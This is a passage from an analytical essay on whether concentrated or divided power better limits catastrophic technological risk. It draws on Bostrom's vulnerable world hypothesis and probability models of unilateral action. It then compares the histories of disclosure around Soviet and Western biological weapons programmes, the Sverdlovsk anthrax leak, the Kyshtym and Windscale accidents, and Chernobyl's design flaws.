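Bostrom's paper makes the strongest case for central authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how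 it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He calls the world's present state the semi-anarchic default condition, and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, will want to cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

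Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could not be deterred, the world today would have about 8,000 such people. Banning the materials would be hopeless, and changing people's motives would do little. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because for many possible technologies the remaining half would still be more than enough to cause the destruction.

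This leaves what he calls preventive policing: watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

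Policing would do nothing about dangers that come from states. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, a nuclear power can destroy all of its enemy's weapons by striking first, so each side has a reason to attack before the other does. Only global governance strong enough to make states cooperate would reliably solve this problem. Such governance would also be needed for a much worse version of global warming, in which millions of people each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe no government can prevent alone.

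The argument therefore gives little support to ordinary dictatorship. A dictator with an excellent police force might stop a terrorist, but a world of 200 dictators would still have arms races. Global governance also doesn't require a single ruler, because it could be set up so that several bodies must consent before it acts.

### Objections to central authority

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. His warning matters because a surveillance state is certain to do harm once somebody builds it, whereas a technology that would destroy civilization by default may not exist.

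Cremer and Kemp object that an authoritarian state could take over the surveillance system. They say Bostrom argues that such a system is needed, which slightly overstates his position. He says a general defence against easily used weapons of mass destruction would require it, but he leaves the opposing arguments almost entirely for others to weigh. Their worry still applies, because a government with this system could also identify anyone organising to remove it. Caplan fears the extreme version, a permanent totalitarian world government.

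Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, study the attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put atomic energy under international control, including the American proposal known as the Baruch Plan. The attempts failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that cooperation may be risky and face many obstacles, and that policymaking in such a period may look more like muddling through than grand strategy.

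The most basic objection is that a central authority strong enough to stop everyone can also make a mistake that affects everyone. Bostrom's own classification includes this possibility as a type-0 vulnerability, in which the leading actors are perfectly coordinated and agree to use a technology because they think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but miss a hidden danger. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Better coordination would not prevent such a mistake, although more independent checking might.

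### The unilateralist's curse and two kinds of pluralism

Many independent decision-makers can be a protection or a danger, depending on what each can do alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed the danger in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several well-meaning scientists each estimate whether publishing a dangerous discovery would do more good than harm. If any of them can publish alone, the most optimistic one decides for the group. As the group grows, so does the chance that somebody's estimate is badly wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in such cases should give weight to the group's judgement and not simply act on their own.

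Suppose that a project is harmful and that each of three actors would independently approve it with probability 0.3. If one ruler decides, the project goes ahead 30% of the time. If all three must agree, it goes ahead 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If any one of them can proceed alone, it goes ahead 65.7% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

"Pluralism" can mean that several bodies, such as a legislature and a court, can each block a project, or that rival states or laboratories can each proceed without anyone's consent. The first arrangement makes a harmful project less likely and the second makes it more likely, so a person can consistently want more checks within each country and fewer countries with the technology.

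These figures again assume that the actors judge independently. The table compares full independence with cases in which all three share a single judgement half of the time or all of the time.

| Who can start the project | Independent judgements | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Three actors who must all agree | 2.7% | 16.4% | 30% |
| Three actors who can each act alone | 65.7% | 47.9% | 30% |

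Checks within states also affect the risk from competition between them. If three states each have three independent bodies that must agree, each state starts the harmful project 2.7% of the time, and the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.973³ ≈ 7.9%. With one ruler in each of the three states, the chance is 65.7%, and with a single world ruler it is 30%. On these numbers, adding vetoes within every state reduces the risk more than putting one person in charge of the world.

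However, rivalry can weaken the vetoes. If fear of the other states raises each body's probability of wrongly approving the project from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that at least one of the three states goes ahead rises from 7.9% to about 52%. This is probably the best version of the rivalry argument, because it explains how a democracy could keep all its formal checks and still take a terrible risk. The number of competitors may also affect how much risk each accepts. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an AI industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

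Vetoes can also make a dangerous programme harder to stop. Suppose three bodies must all agree to end a programme that is already running, and each independently has a 70% chance of agreeing. They would end it only 34% of the time, while a single ruler with the same judgement would end it 70% of the time. It would be safer to require all three to approve starting a dangerous programme and let any one of them stop it, though the same rule would make useful programmes easy to stop too.

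### Where the views part

If rivalry matters more than concentrated power, democracies and autocracies facing similar threats should choose to build similar weapons, and both should slow down when the threat recedes. If concentrated power is the main problem, autocracies should start more programmes that an independent body would have refused, including ones with no military purpose. Cremer and Kemp's argument suggests looking at whether the people exposed to a risk had any say in it, whichever country they lived in.

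Honesty about accidents is a better test of the difference between regimes. Both sides in an arms race have reasons to conceal an accident at a weapons site, so secrecy about such accidents tells us little about the effect of autocracy. Civilian accidents are more informative because governments have less of a national security excuse for hiding them.

The views also differ on error correction. A single ruler can end a harmful policy faster once he accepts that it is harmful, but divided government gives the policy's critics more ways to be heard. Only evidence of how long bad policies lasted under each system can settle which effect is larger.

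Disagreement is sharpest over the control of weapons. Bostrom's argument supports keeping the most destructive technologies away from individuals and most states, and perhaps under a common authority. Critics of elites fear whoever runs that authority. Those who stress rivalry would ask whether each side can trust the other not to strike first, since even a well-governed state may act dangerously if it expects an imminent attack.

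## Biological weapons: the Soviet programme and the American renunciation

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. Two years later the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Both governments had nuclear arsenals and each saw the other as its main enemy, so rivalry alone does not explain why they chose differently.

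Rivalry does not explain the start of the Soviet programme very well either. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) dates it to 1928 and says no other country had one then. The United States began its programme in 1943, during the Second World War.

| Years | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Nixon ends the offensive programme | Officers consider dropping a stagnant programme |
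| 1971–1972 | The Army destroys its stockpile | The leadership approves a massive expansion |
| 1974–1975 | Senators find toxin that the CIA had kept | The government founds Biopreparat |
| 1977–1979 | The Army discloses its open-air tests | Anthrax escapes at Sverdlovsk |
| 1989–1992 | Washington and London press Moscow to stop | Two senior scientists defect, and Boris Yeltsin admits the programme |

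The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but Leitenberg notes that the Americans and Soviets agreed on a text without either provision. The treaty therefore did little to deter a government that meant to cheat, and the United States, a democracy, was partly responsible for that.

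### Why Nixon stopped

According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the American programme had finally reached fruition after 25 years when Nixon ended it, and one of the official reasons was that biological weapons were unpredictable. The United States also didn't need them, because it could answer any attack with nuclear weapons, and a slow weapon that was hard to control added little to that threat. Nixon's advisers also worried that biological weapons were cheap enough for small countries to copy, so if the United States went on perfecting them, it would be showing others how to threaten it.

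Nixon also faced political pressure. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground, shortly after a nerve gas test. The Army paid for the animals but would not accept responsibility. Television reports and congressional hearings followed, and days before Nixon's announcement Congress passed a law restricting open-air tests.

It is hard to say how much the outcry mattered. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, and Nixon kept the chemical arsenal, promising only not to use lethal chemicals first. If public anger about the sheep had driven his decision, he would probably have ended the chemical programme before the biological one. Congress had also funded biological weapons for a quarter of a century with little curiosity about them. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability and were overruled, so professional military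 opinion did not settle the matter either. The protests probably led the government to review the programme in 1969, and the review went against the weapons because they had little military value.

American compliance was good but imperfect. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that CIA officers had kept a small stock of toxin that Nixon had ordered destroyed. The stock was trivial compared with the Soviet programme, but it took an outside body with legal powers to find it.

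### How the Soviet Union chose the opposite

Some senior Soviet officers had much the same doubts as Nixon. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites a former weapons scientist who recalled that by the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that the military command considered closing it. Many officers believed that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, but their view did not prevail.

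Zilinskas attributes the outcome mainly to two men. Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the programme, wanted to keep and enlarge it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), wanted money for modern biology, in which the Soviet Union had fallen far behind. Several former colleagues said that weapons did not interest him. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that the party's Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." If this account is right, the enlarged programme began partly as a way to get laboratories funded.

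Hardly anyone was in a position to object. Brezhnev disliked military questions, and the Politburo generally left them to the Ministry of Defence, whose General Staff defined both the threat and the weapons needed to meet it. Once officials understood that Brezhnev favoured a policy, they carried it out without question. Because the programme was about to become illegal, it was more secret than the nuclear one, and few officers even on the General Staff knew of it. Brezhnev's regime was party-based, and the party's leaders had let a small group of soldiers and scientists decide, so this does not look like a case of a dictator forcing through a reckless plan.

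That group also controlled the evidence. Former weapons scientists recalled that KGB officers told them all that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known better. But military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to win funds for weapons, and a Politburo member with no other source could hardly dispute its reports. American openness did little to help. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities, which were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

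From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research, and after November 1969 a double agent falsely told it that offensive work was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

The deception's effect is uncertain, even to the historians who have studied it most closely. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their long history of the Soviet programme that it may have led to a massive expansion of work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since false reports might have enlarged one part of the programme without causing the whole. Regardless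 of its effect, a small group inside a democracy had taken a serious risk without the knowledge of the president's own security staff.

Much of the Soviet story is a reconstruction. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the joint history draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, some Central Committee papers and declassified Western documents. But the Soviet papers on the original decision are still secret, and the scientists who have talked lacked the clearances to see how their leaders made it.

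### Biopreparat and the people who knew

The Soviet government created Biopreparat in April 1974, officially as a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. It did make them, which gave it excellent cover, but it answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, the department in charge of biological weapons. Leitenberg describes it as one of four parts of the programme, alongside facilities in the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health, and counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in all. The historian Anthony Rimmington gives Biopreparat alone at least 40 facilities by 1988. The figures may differ because many of Biopreparat's plants also did ordinary pharmaceutical work. Estimates of its staff range from 30,000 to 40,000.

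No senior insider told the outside world about the programme for fifteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main research institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. His account persuaded the British and American governments that the programme was far larger than they had thought, and in March 1990 they formally asked Moscow to end it. Western inspectors visited four sites in 1991. Their hosts were evasive, and the inspectors found tanks that had been cleaned and laboratories emptied of equipment. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

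Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), is the best-known inside account, but it is less reliable on events he heard about from others than on what he saw as a manager. He suggested, for example, that the Red Army had spread tularaemia, a bacterial disease, among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. Historians point out that the disease was already common there, and that there is no mention of such an attack in either army's records from the time.

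Mikhail Gorbachev certainly knew about the programme. Leitenberg bases this on Politburo documents, which record discussion of it from November 1986 under the name "Special Problems". Officials considered destroying the stockpiles but keeping the rest of the programme, and even the destruction seems not to have begun until late 1989. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government about the programme up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. But he was losing control of the country, and his military officials habitually lied to him, so it is unclear how much of the programme he could have closed.

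Yeltsin did only a little better. In 1992 he admitted that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers responsible, but they kept their posts, and American and British officials concluded that the work was continuing that September. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories but let the negotiations lapse, and in 2014 three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin the government again said that the programme had only ever been defensive.

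### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

The programme's worst known accident happened on 2 April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people east of the Urals. Anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory called Compound 19 and killed at least 66 people.

The state imposed this risk on people who knew nothing about it. Compound 19 had housing for about 5,000 people, and a crowded residential district began a short way to the south. Nobody outside the military could have objected to the site, because officially nothing dangerous happened there. In his memoir, Alibek blames a filter that workers had removed and not replaced, but he heard the story second-hand. If he is right, there was a warning inside the plant that did not reach anyone outside it.

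The military did not warn anybody afterwards either. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, even the local health authorities were not told, and they might have saved more lives if they had known what they were facing. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and about 80% of the 59,000 people eligible for vaccination received at least one dose. But the official explanation was that people had eaten infected animals, so posters told residents to beware of uninspected meat, and inspectors burned meat at road checkpoints.

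The story reached the Western press in early 1980. American intelligence analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring and, according to the National Security Archive, found signs of a serious accident, including roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. They had held this evidence for months without seeing what it meant. Soviet officials stuck to the meat explanation and in 1988 sent physicians to the United States to present it, with a count of 96 cases and 64 deaths. Several American scientists who heard the physicians found their case plausible but wanted more evidence.

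In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) describe visits to the city in 1992 and 1993 to investigate the outbreak. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they had to reconstruct events from other sources. They checked a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had used to compensate families, against gravestones, hospital lists and notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. They removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

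Next they asked relatives and friends where the victims had been in the first week of April. They could place 66 of the 77 patients at both a home and a workplace, and linked 60 of these to a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Fifty-five of the 60 lived or worked in the strip. The other five lived and worked elsewhere but had attended a military reserve class there that began on Monday 2 April. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records from the city's airport show that the wind blew along this line for most of that Monday and very rarely during the rest of the month.

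Bad meat could hardly have produced that pattern, because people buy food all over a city and its distribution does not follow the wind. Russian pathologists had also found in autopsies that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. Meselson and colleagues could not explain why nobody under 24 had fallen ill, did no interviews inside Compound 19, and did not learn what its staff were doing that day. Those gaps leave the cause of the leak open, but they do not cast much doubt on where the anthrax came from. The official death toll was nearly right, although the explanation of bad meat was false.

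In May 1992, thirteen years after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, Yeltsin acknowledged that "our military developments were the cause". He had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. Even in 1992, the chairman of his own disarmament committee expressed doubt that the infection had come from the laboratory.

The Soviet leadership responded to accidents mostly by moving the work elsewhere. Zilinskas reports that after the accident at Sverdlovsk, the military closed the production plant there and transferred its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. In the late 1930s, a weapons researcher had unknowingly carried plague to Moscow, and he and two other people died. Health officials contained the outbreak quickly, and the Kremlin ordered his institute to move far from the capital. Both moves reduced the risk to a particular city, but the programme continued.

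### Two less certain cases

Eight years before Sverdlovsk, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people caught it and three died, two of them children, according to Herald-Standard's *Research suggests smallpox killed three in Russia*. The first patient had been aboard a fisheries research ship, which RFE/RL (2002) says strayed too close to Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons. The authorities kept the outbreak secret, and people abroad learned the details only in 2002, when researchers in California released a translation of the official Soviet report.

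A weapons test is a likely source of the Aralsk outbreak, but nobody has proved it. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report*, say only that the outbreak "may have originated" in a test. Soviet investigators thought the patient had caught the disease during a port call. The strongest evidence for a test is testimony from Pyotr Burgasov, a former senior health official, who linked the outbreak to smallpox from the island. In an interview quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2002), he said he had told Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, about it at the time. Burgasov's credibility is open to question because he had also co-written a defence of the meat explanation for Sverdlovsk. But his testimony on Aralsk is probably more credible, because it embarrassed his own side.

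How the 1977 influenza outbreak began is even less certain. A strain that had disappeared from human circulation twenty years earlier returned that year in China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world. It mainly affected people under about 25, who had no immunity to it. It was almost identical to viruses from around 1950, whereas a virus circulating naturally would have changed a great deal by 1977. Most virologists therefore think it came from a frozen sample, and the evidence for that is fairly strong.

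How the virus escaped is less clear. Some suspect a laboratory accident and others a vaccine trial that used live virus. The virologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004 that it was thought to have come from trials on several thousand military recruits in the Far East, but his source was a personal communication from a Chinese colleague. The first known cases were in China, which had not reported them promptly, and both governments denied that their laboratories were responsible. Nobody has produced good evidence that a weapons programme was involved. The case fits the view that autocracies conceal accidents, but counting it as proof would be circular, because the concealment is part of what has yet to be established.

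### Secret tests and laboratory accidents in democracies

Democratic governments also exposed their citizens to bacteria without telling them. In September 1950 a US Navy ship sprayed San Francisco with bacteria that its scientists believed harmless, to find out how a biological attack would spread. Soon afterwards eleven patients at a local hospital developed a rare infection with the same species, and one of them, Edward Nevin, died. Whether the test caused his death is still disputed. His family learned of the test from a newspaper in 1976, and in 1977 the Army told the Senate that it had carried out 239 secret open-air tests between 1949 and 1969. The Nevins sued and lost because the courts held that the government was immune.

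The British record is similar. The Ministry of Defence conducted more than a hundred secret trials between 1940 and 1979, some over large parts of the country, and published a full account only in 2002. Independent reviews judged that the risk to most people had been very small. In a more dangerous trial off the Scottish island of Lewis in 1952, a fishing trawler, the *Carella*, sailed through a cloud of plague bacteria, and the authorities decided not to tell the crew. Naval vessels shadowed the trawler and listened for a call for medical help, but none came. The crew did not learn of their exposure for about half a century.

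While their programmes were secret, the democracies were no better than the Soviet Union at disclosure. Disclosure took 26 years for San Francisco and about fifty for the *Carella*, compared with thirteen for Sverdlovsk and about thirty for Aralsk. The comparison is a little unfair, since a government has more to explain when dozens of people are dead, and 66 funerals would have been much harder to hide in San Francisco. But the crew of the *Carella* were lucky, and British officials, much like Soviet officers in 1979, chose to keep a secret from people who might have needed treatment.

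Accidents outside the secret programmes seem to have been handled much more openly. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, caught smallpox in a University of Birmingham building that housed a laboratory, and died. The public knew within days, health officials traced her contacts, and the government ordered an inquiry. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright research site in southern England, and official investigators reported within about five weeks that leaking drains were the probable route.

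Openness of this kind does not prevent mistakes, and the press and Congress cannot act on a mistake until somebody notices it. In 2015 a commercial laboratory discovered that the US Army's site at Dugway had sent it live anthrax in a sample that should have been dead. The Defense Department announced the error within days, and its investigators found that Dugway had been making the same mistake for over ten years and had sent live samples to laboratories in several countries, though nobody fell ill.

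### How much the type of regime explains

Soviet and American officers had similar doubts about biological weapons, and both countries had nuclear weapons as an alternative, so low military value cannot by itself explain why only the United States stopped. The difference in regime is a good candidate. The American programme's existence was public, so scientists, reporters and members of Congress with no stake in it could argue about whether it was worth having. In Moscow, almost everyone who knew enough to argue depended on the programme for money or rank, so any warning would have had to go through people who benefited from ignoring it.

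But the two countries differed in other ways too. The Soviet General Staff thought the United States was ahead in the nuclear competition, which gave it more reason to take risks, and it was preparing for a possible war with China after the border fighting of 1969. The Soviet Union was also behind in biology, which gave its scientists a motive American scientists lacked to promote biological weapons to their government. With only two countries to compare, we cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effects of their political systems.

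Other countries add a little evidence. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and South Africa under apartheid both had biological weapons programmes in the 1980s, and neither was a full democracy. Nobody has exposed a programme on the Soviet scale in a democracy since the convention came into force. This is probably stronger evidence because secrets leak more easily from democracies, so a large programme in one would have been more likely to come to light. But most of the autocracies that joined the convention have never been caught breaking it, so concentrated power may make such a programme easier to start without making it likely.

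The two countries differed most clearly in their ability to end a bad policy. Nixon ended the American programme, although a ruler with fewer checks should find this easier. The Army obeyed him, and American and foreign reporters watched it dispose of the weapons. Gorbachev had Politburo papers on the Soviet programme for years and did not close it. Yeltsin ordered it closed, but he left the same officers in charge, and no press or legislature could look inside their laboratories, so he could not tell whether they had obeyed.

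## Reactor accidents: what governments knew and what they disclosed

In the autumn of 1957, a Soviet and a British nuclear plant had serious accidents eleven days apart. Both plants made plutonium for nuclear bombs and both accidents spread radioactivity over farmland, so the two governments had much the same reasons to keep quiet. The Soviet accident was far bigger, though, and so more embarrassing to admit.

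### Kyshtym and Windscale

The Soviet plant Mayak, near Kyshtym in the Urals, kept liquid nuclear waste in cooled tanks. One tank's cooling failed, the waste dried out and heated up, and on 29 September 1957 it exploded. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) puts the contaminated area at 20,000 square kilometres, home to 270,000 people. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 of them over the next two years and, according to Sky History, did not tell them exactly why. The Soviet government first admitted the explosion in June 1989, nearly 32 years later (*Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, Los Angeles Times).

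By then, accounts of the accident had been circulating in the West for over a decade. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described it in *New Scientist* in 1976. According to a file of the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, Soviet officials told American officials who asked about the accident that they knew nothing of such incidents and dealt only with peaceful power stations. They may have been telling the truth, since a separate weapons ministry ran Mayak.

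According to Rabl, the CIA already had a clear picture of the Soviet accident by 1960 from informants and aerial photographs. The agency released its reports only in November 1977, after a citizens' group requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reports that the group accused the agency of hiding the accident for nearly twenty years. Rabl thinks American officials feared damage to the nuclear industry's image and wanted to avoid questions about Hanford, their own plutonium site.

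The CIA's internal memorandum *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978) partly supports him. It advised against publishing an unclassified account, because the agency might "get caught in the middle" of the American argument over nuclear power and waste. But it also described the actual cause, an explosion in a waste store, as "a scientifically incredible event". So "clear picture" is probably too strong. The CIA knew there had been a serious accident, but two decades later its scientific staff still had the cause wrong, and secrecy had kept the evidence from most of the people who might have corrected them. In 1979 researchers at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, published an analysis that supported Medvedev.

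The British accident was a fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, where Britain had hurriedly built two air-cooled reactors to make plutonium. Neutrons cause energy to build up in the graphite of such reactors, and operators must occasionally heat the core to release it. During one such release, temperatures rose through 9 and 10 October 1957, and the instruments were badly placed to show where the core was hottest. At 16:30 on 10 October, staff looked inside and saw fuel glowing red. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, issued a statement at 13:00 the next day, twenty and a half hours later, and further statements on each of the following four days, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1986).

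The public learned of the fire quickly, but in reassuring terms. The authorities banned milk from nearby farms and paid farmers for the milk they threw away. Newspapers called the fire a "mishap" and told readers that radiation levels were not dangerous (Batten 2011).

The physicist William Penney led an inquiry that interviewed 37 people in nine days and reported on 26 October. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told his Cabinet that publishing the report would not be in the public interest. He ordered a rewrite, and officials tried to retrieve every copy of the original, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*. On 8 November Macmillan gave Parliament what he called a "less technical version" (Hansard, 1957). The government released the original in January 1988, under a rule that opened government papers after thirty years.

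In 1988 the Authority's secretary said the government had worried about American opinion because it wanted to protect its nuclear links with the United States. This explanation is odd, since an American team had received information from the original inquiry. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988) describes a news report that advisers had warned Macmillan the inquiry's report would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry, which is a simpler explanation.

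How much the British government hid is still debatable. A minister told Parliament that the newly opened papers contained nothing about the causes or effects of the fire that was not already public (Hansard, 1988). Scientists employed by the Authority had published work in 1958 on polonium, one of the more dangerous substances released. Estimates of the harm have since grown, but mainly because of better science. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reports that researchers who re-examined the weather and the fallout doubled the estimated release and raised the estimate of possible cancers by several dozen.

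Macmillan seems to have withheld mainly a frank judgement of the people in charge, rather than the physical facts. Parliament was poorly placed to make that judgement itself. When a member asked for a completely independent committee, Macmillan answered that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another.

The British government announced its accident in less than a day, while the Soviet government took 32 years to announce its own. Soviet officials could empty whole villages without any newspaper mentioning it, whereas Macmillan could not have stopped Cumbrian farmers from asking why they were pouring away milk. Military secrecy cannot explain the difference in disclosure. The size of the Soviet accident might explain some reluctance, but not how the government managed to stay silent.

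### How the Chernobyl reactor could run out of control

The Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine used RBMK reactors. Like any reactor, an RBMK ran on a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Graphite in the core slowed the neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium atoms, and water carried away the heat.

The water also absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbed fewer, so when the water boiled, the reaction sped up and produced more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "void" means a steam bubble. Most Western reactors use water to slow the neutrons as well as to cool the core, so losing water weakens the reaction.

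Reactivity can be measured in units of β, the small share of neutrons, under 1%, that emerge some time after an atom splits. When reactivity is positive but below 1β, the chain reaction needs these late neutrons to grow, so power rises slowly enough to control. Above 1β, the reaction grows without them, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the agency's safety advisers known as INSAG-7, losing all the water from an RBMK with partly used fuel would add 4 to 5β of reactivity.

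The design documents gave the void coefficient as negative, meaning that more steam in the core would reduce the reactor's power. Soviet measurements contradicted this from 1973 onwards. A Soviet commission, whose findings appear in INSAG-7, attributed the high measured values to a wish to get more energy from each load of fuel. As the fuel aged, operators removed extra absorbers from the core, which saved money and made the steam effect stronger. Safety rules in force when engineers designed Chernobyl's fourth reactor required them to list every departure from the standards. They listed none, so nobody devised measures to compensate for the departures.

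The second flaw was in the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod began to move down, the graphite, which helps the reaction, replaced the neutron-absorbing water at the bottom. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase power in the lower core before reducing it, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

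### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

In 1975 a local surge of power damaged fuel in the first RBMK, at the Leningrad power station. Some experts now regard that accident as a precursor of Chernobyl. INSAG-7 says that the Chernobyl staff never learned the accident's nature or causes, and attributes this to poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants. Institutional loyalties probably made this worse. The weapons ministry, which had the cover name Ministry of Medium Machine Building, was responsible for the reactor's design, while the Ministry of Power ran Chernobyl. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was also part of the weapons ministry.

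Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge on the night of the Chernobyl accident, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that after 1975 the regulations gave operators a minimum number of control rods, or their equivalent, to keep in the core. Below 26, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down the reactor. He said they thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread, and that nobody had told them that with too few rods in the core, steam would have a much larger effect and an emergency shutdown might fail.

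Dyatlov had an obvious interest in saying this, because a Soviet court sentenced him to ten years in prison for the accident. But the IAEA's advisers reached the same conclusion about what the operators understood. They also noted that the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the number and was about 50 metres from the controls.

Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found the control-rod flaw in 1983. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but did not make them. Apparently many people in the industry thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The designer knew about the flaw and no outside body could make him fix it, which is not quite the same as frightened subordinates hiding bad news.

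### What the KGB reported

The KGB watched Chernobyl from the start of construction. LB.ua's *Суто радянське самовбивство* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on the security service's archives, describes an early network of 17 officers and 58 informers. They reported badly welded steel, unauthorised changes to the plans and an unfenced site. In February 1976 the plant received defective water pipes, and the director sent them for installation instead of returning them. The KGB told the regional party committee, but bad pipes kept arriving. In another case, Ukraine's party leader telegraphed a minister in Moscow about damaged waterproofing and asked for a commission to inspect safety.

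At least one warning about Chernobyl went to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) includes a February 1979 KGB report to the committee on shortcomings in the station's construction.

These files are better evidence that the government knew about shoddy building at Chernobyl than that it knew the plant was dangerous, though writers often cite them as proof of the danger. INSAG-7 does not list shoddy building among the causes of the explosion. A modest change to the rods might have prevented the accident, so the historian Volodymyr Viatrovych seems to go too far when he says in 24 Канал's *Чорнобиль став початком кінця для СРСР* (2026) that the system made it inevitable.

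The KGB served as a secret inspectorate, which an autocrat can use instead of a free press. It found real faults, but its officers were there mainly to prevent sabotage, and that shaped what they noticed. They kept this focus after the explosion. *Как СССР искал виновников Чернобыля среди украинских националистов* (Цалик, 2026) describes how they searched for foreign agents and investigated a West German company's visit the previous October. The KGB had 82 recruited agents at the plant by then, and the search found nothing.

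### The explosion and the question of blame

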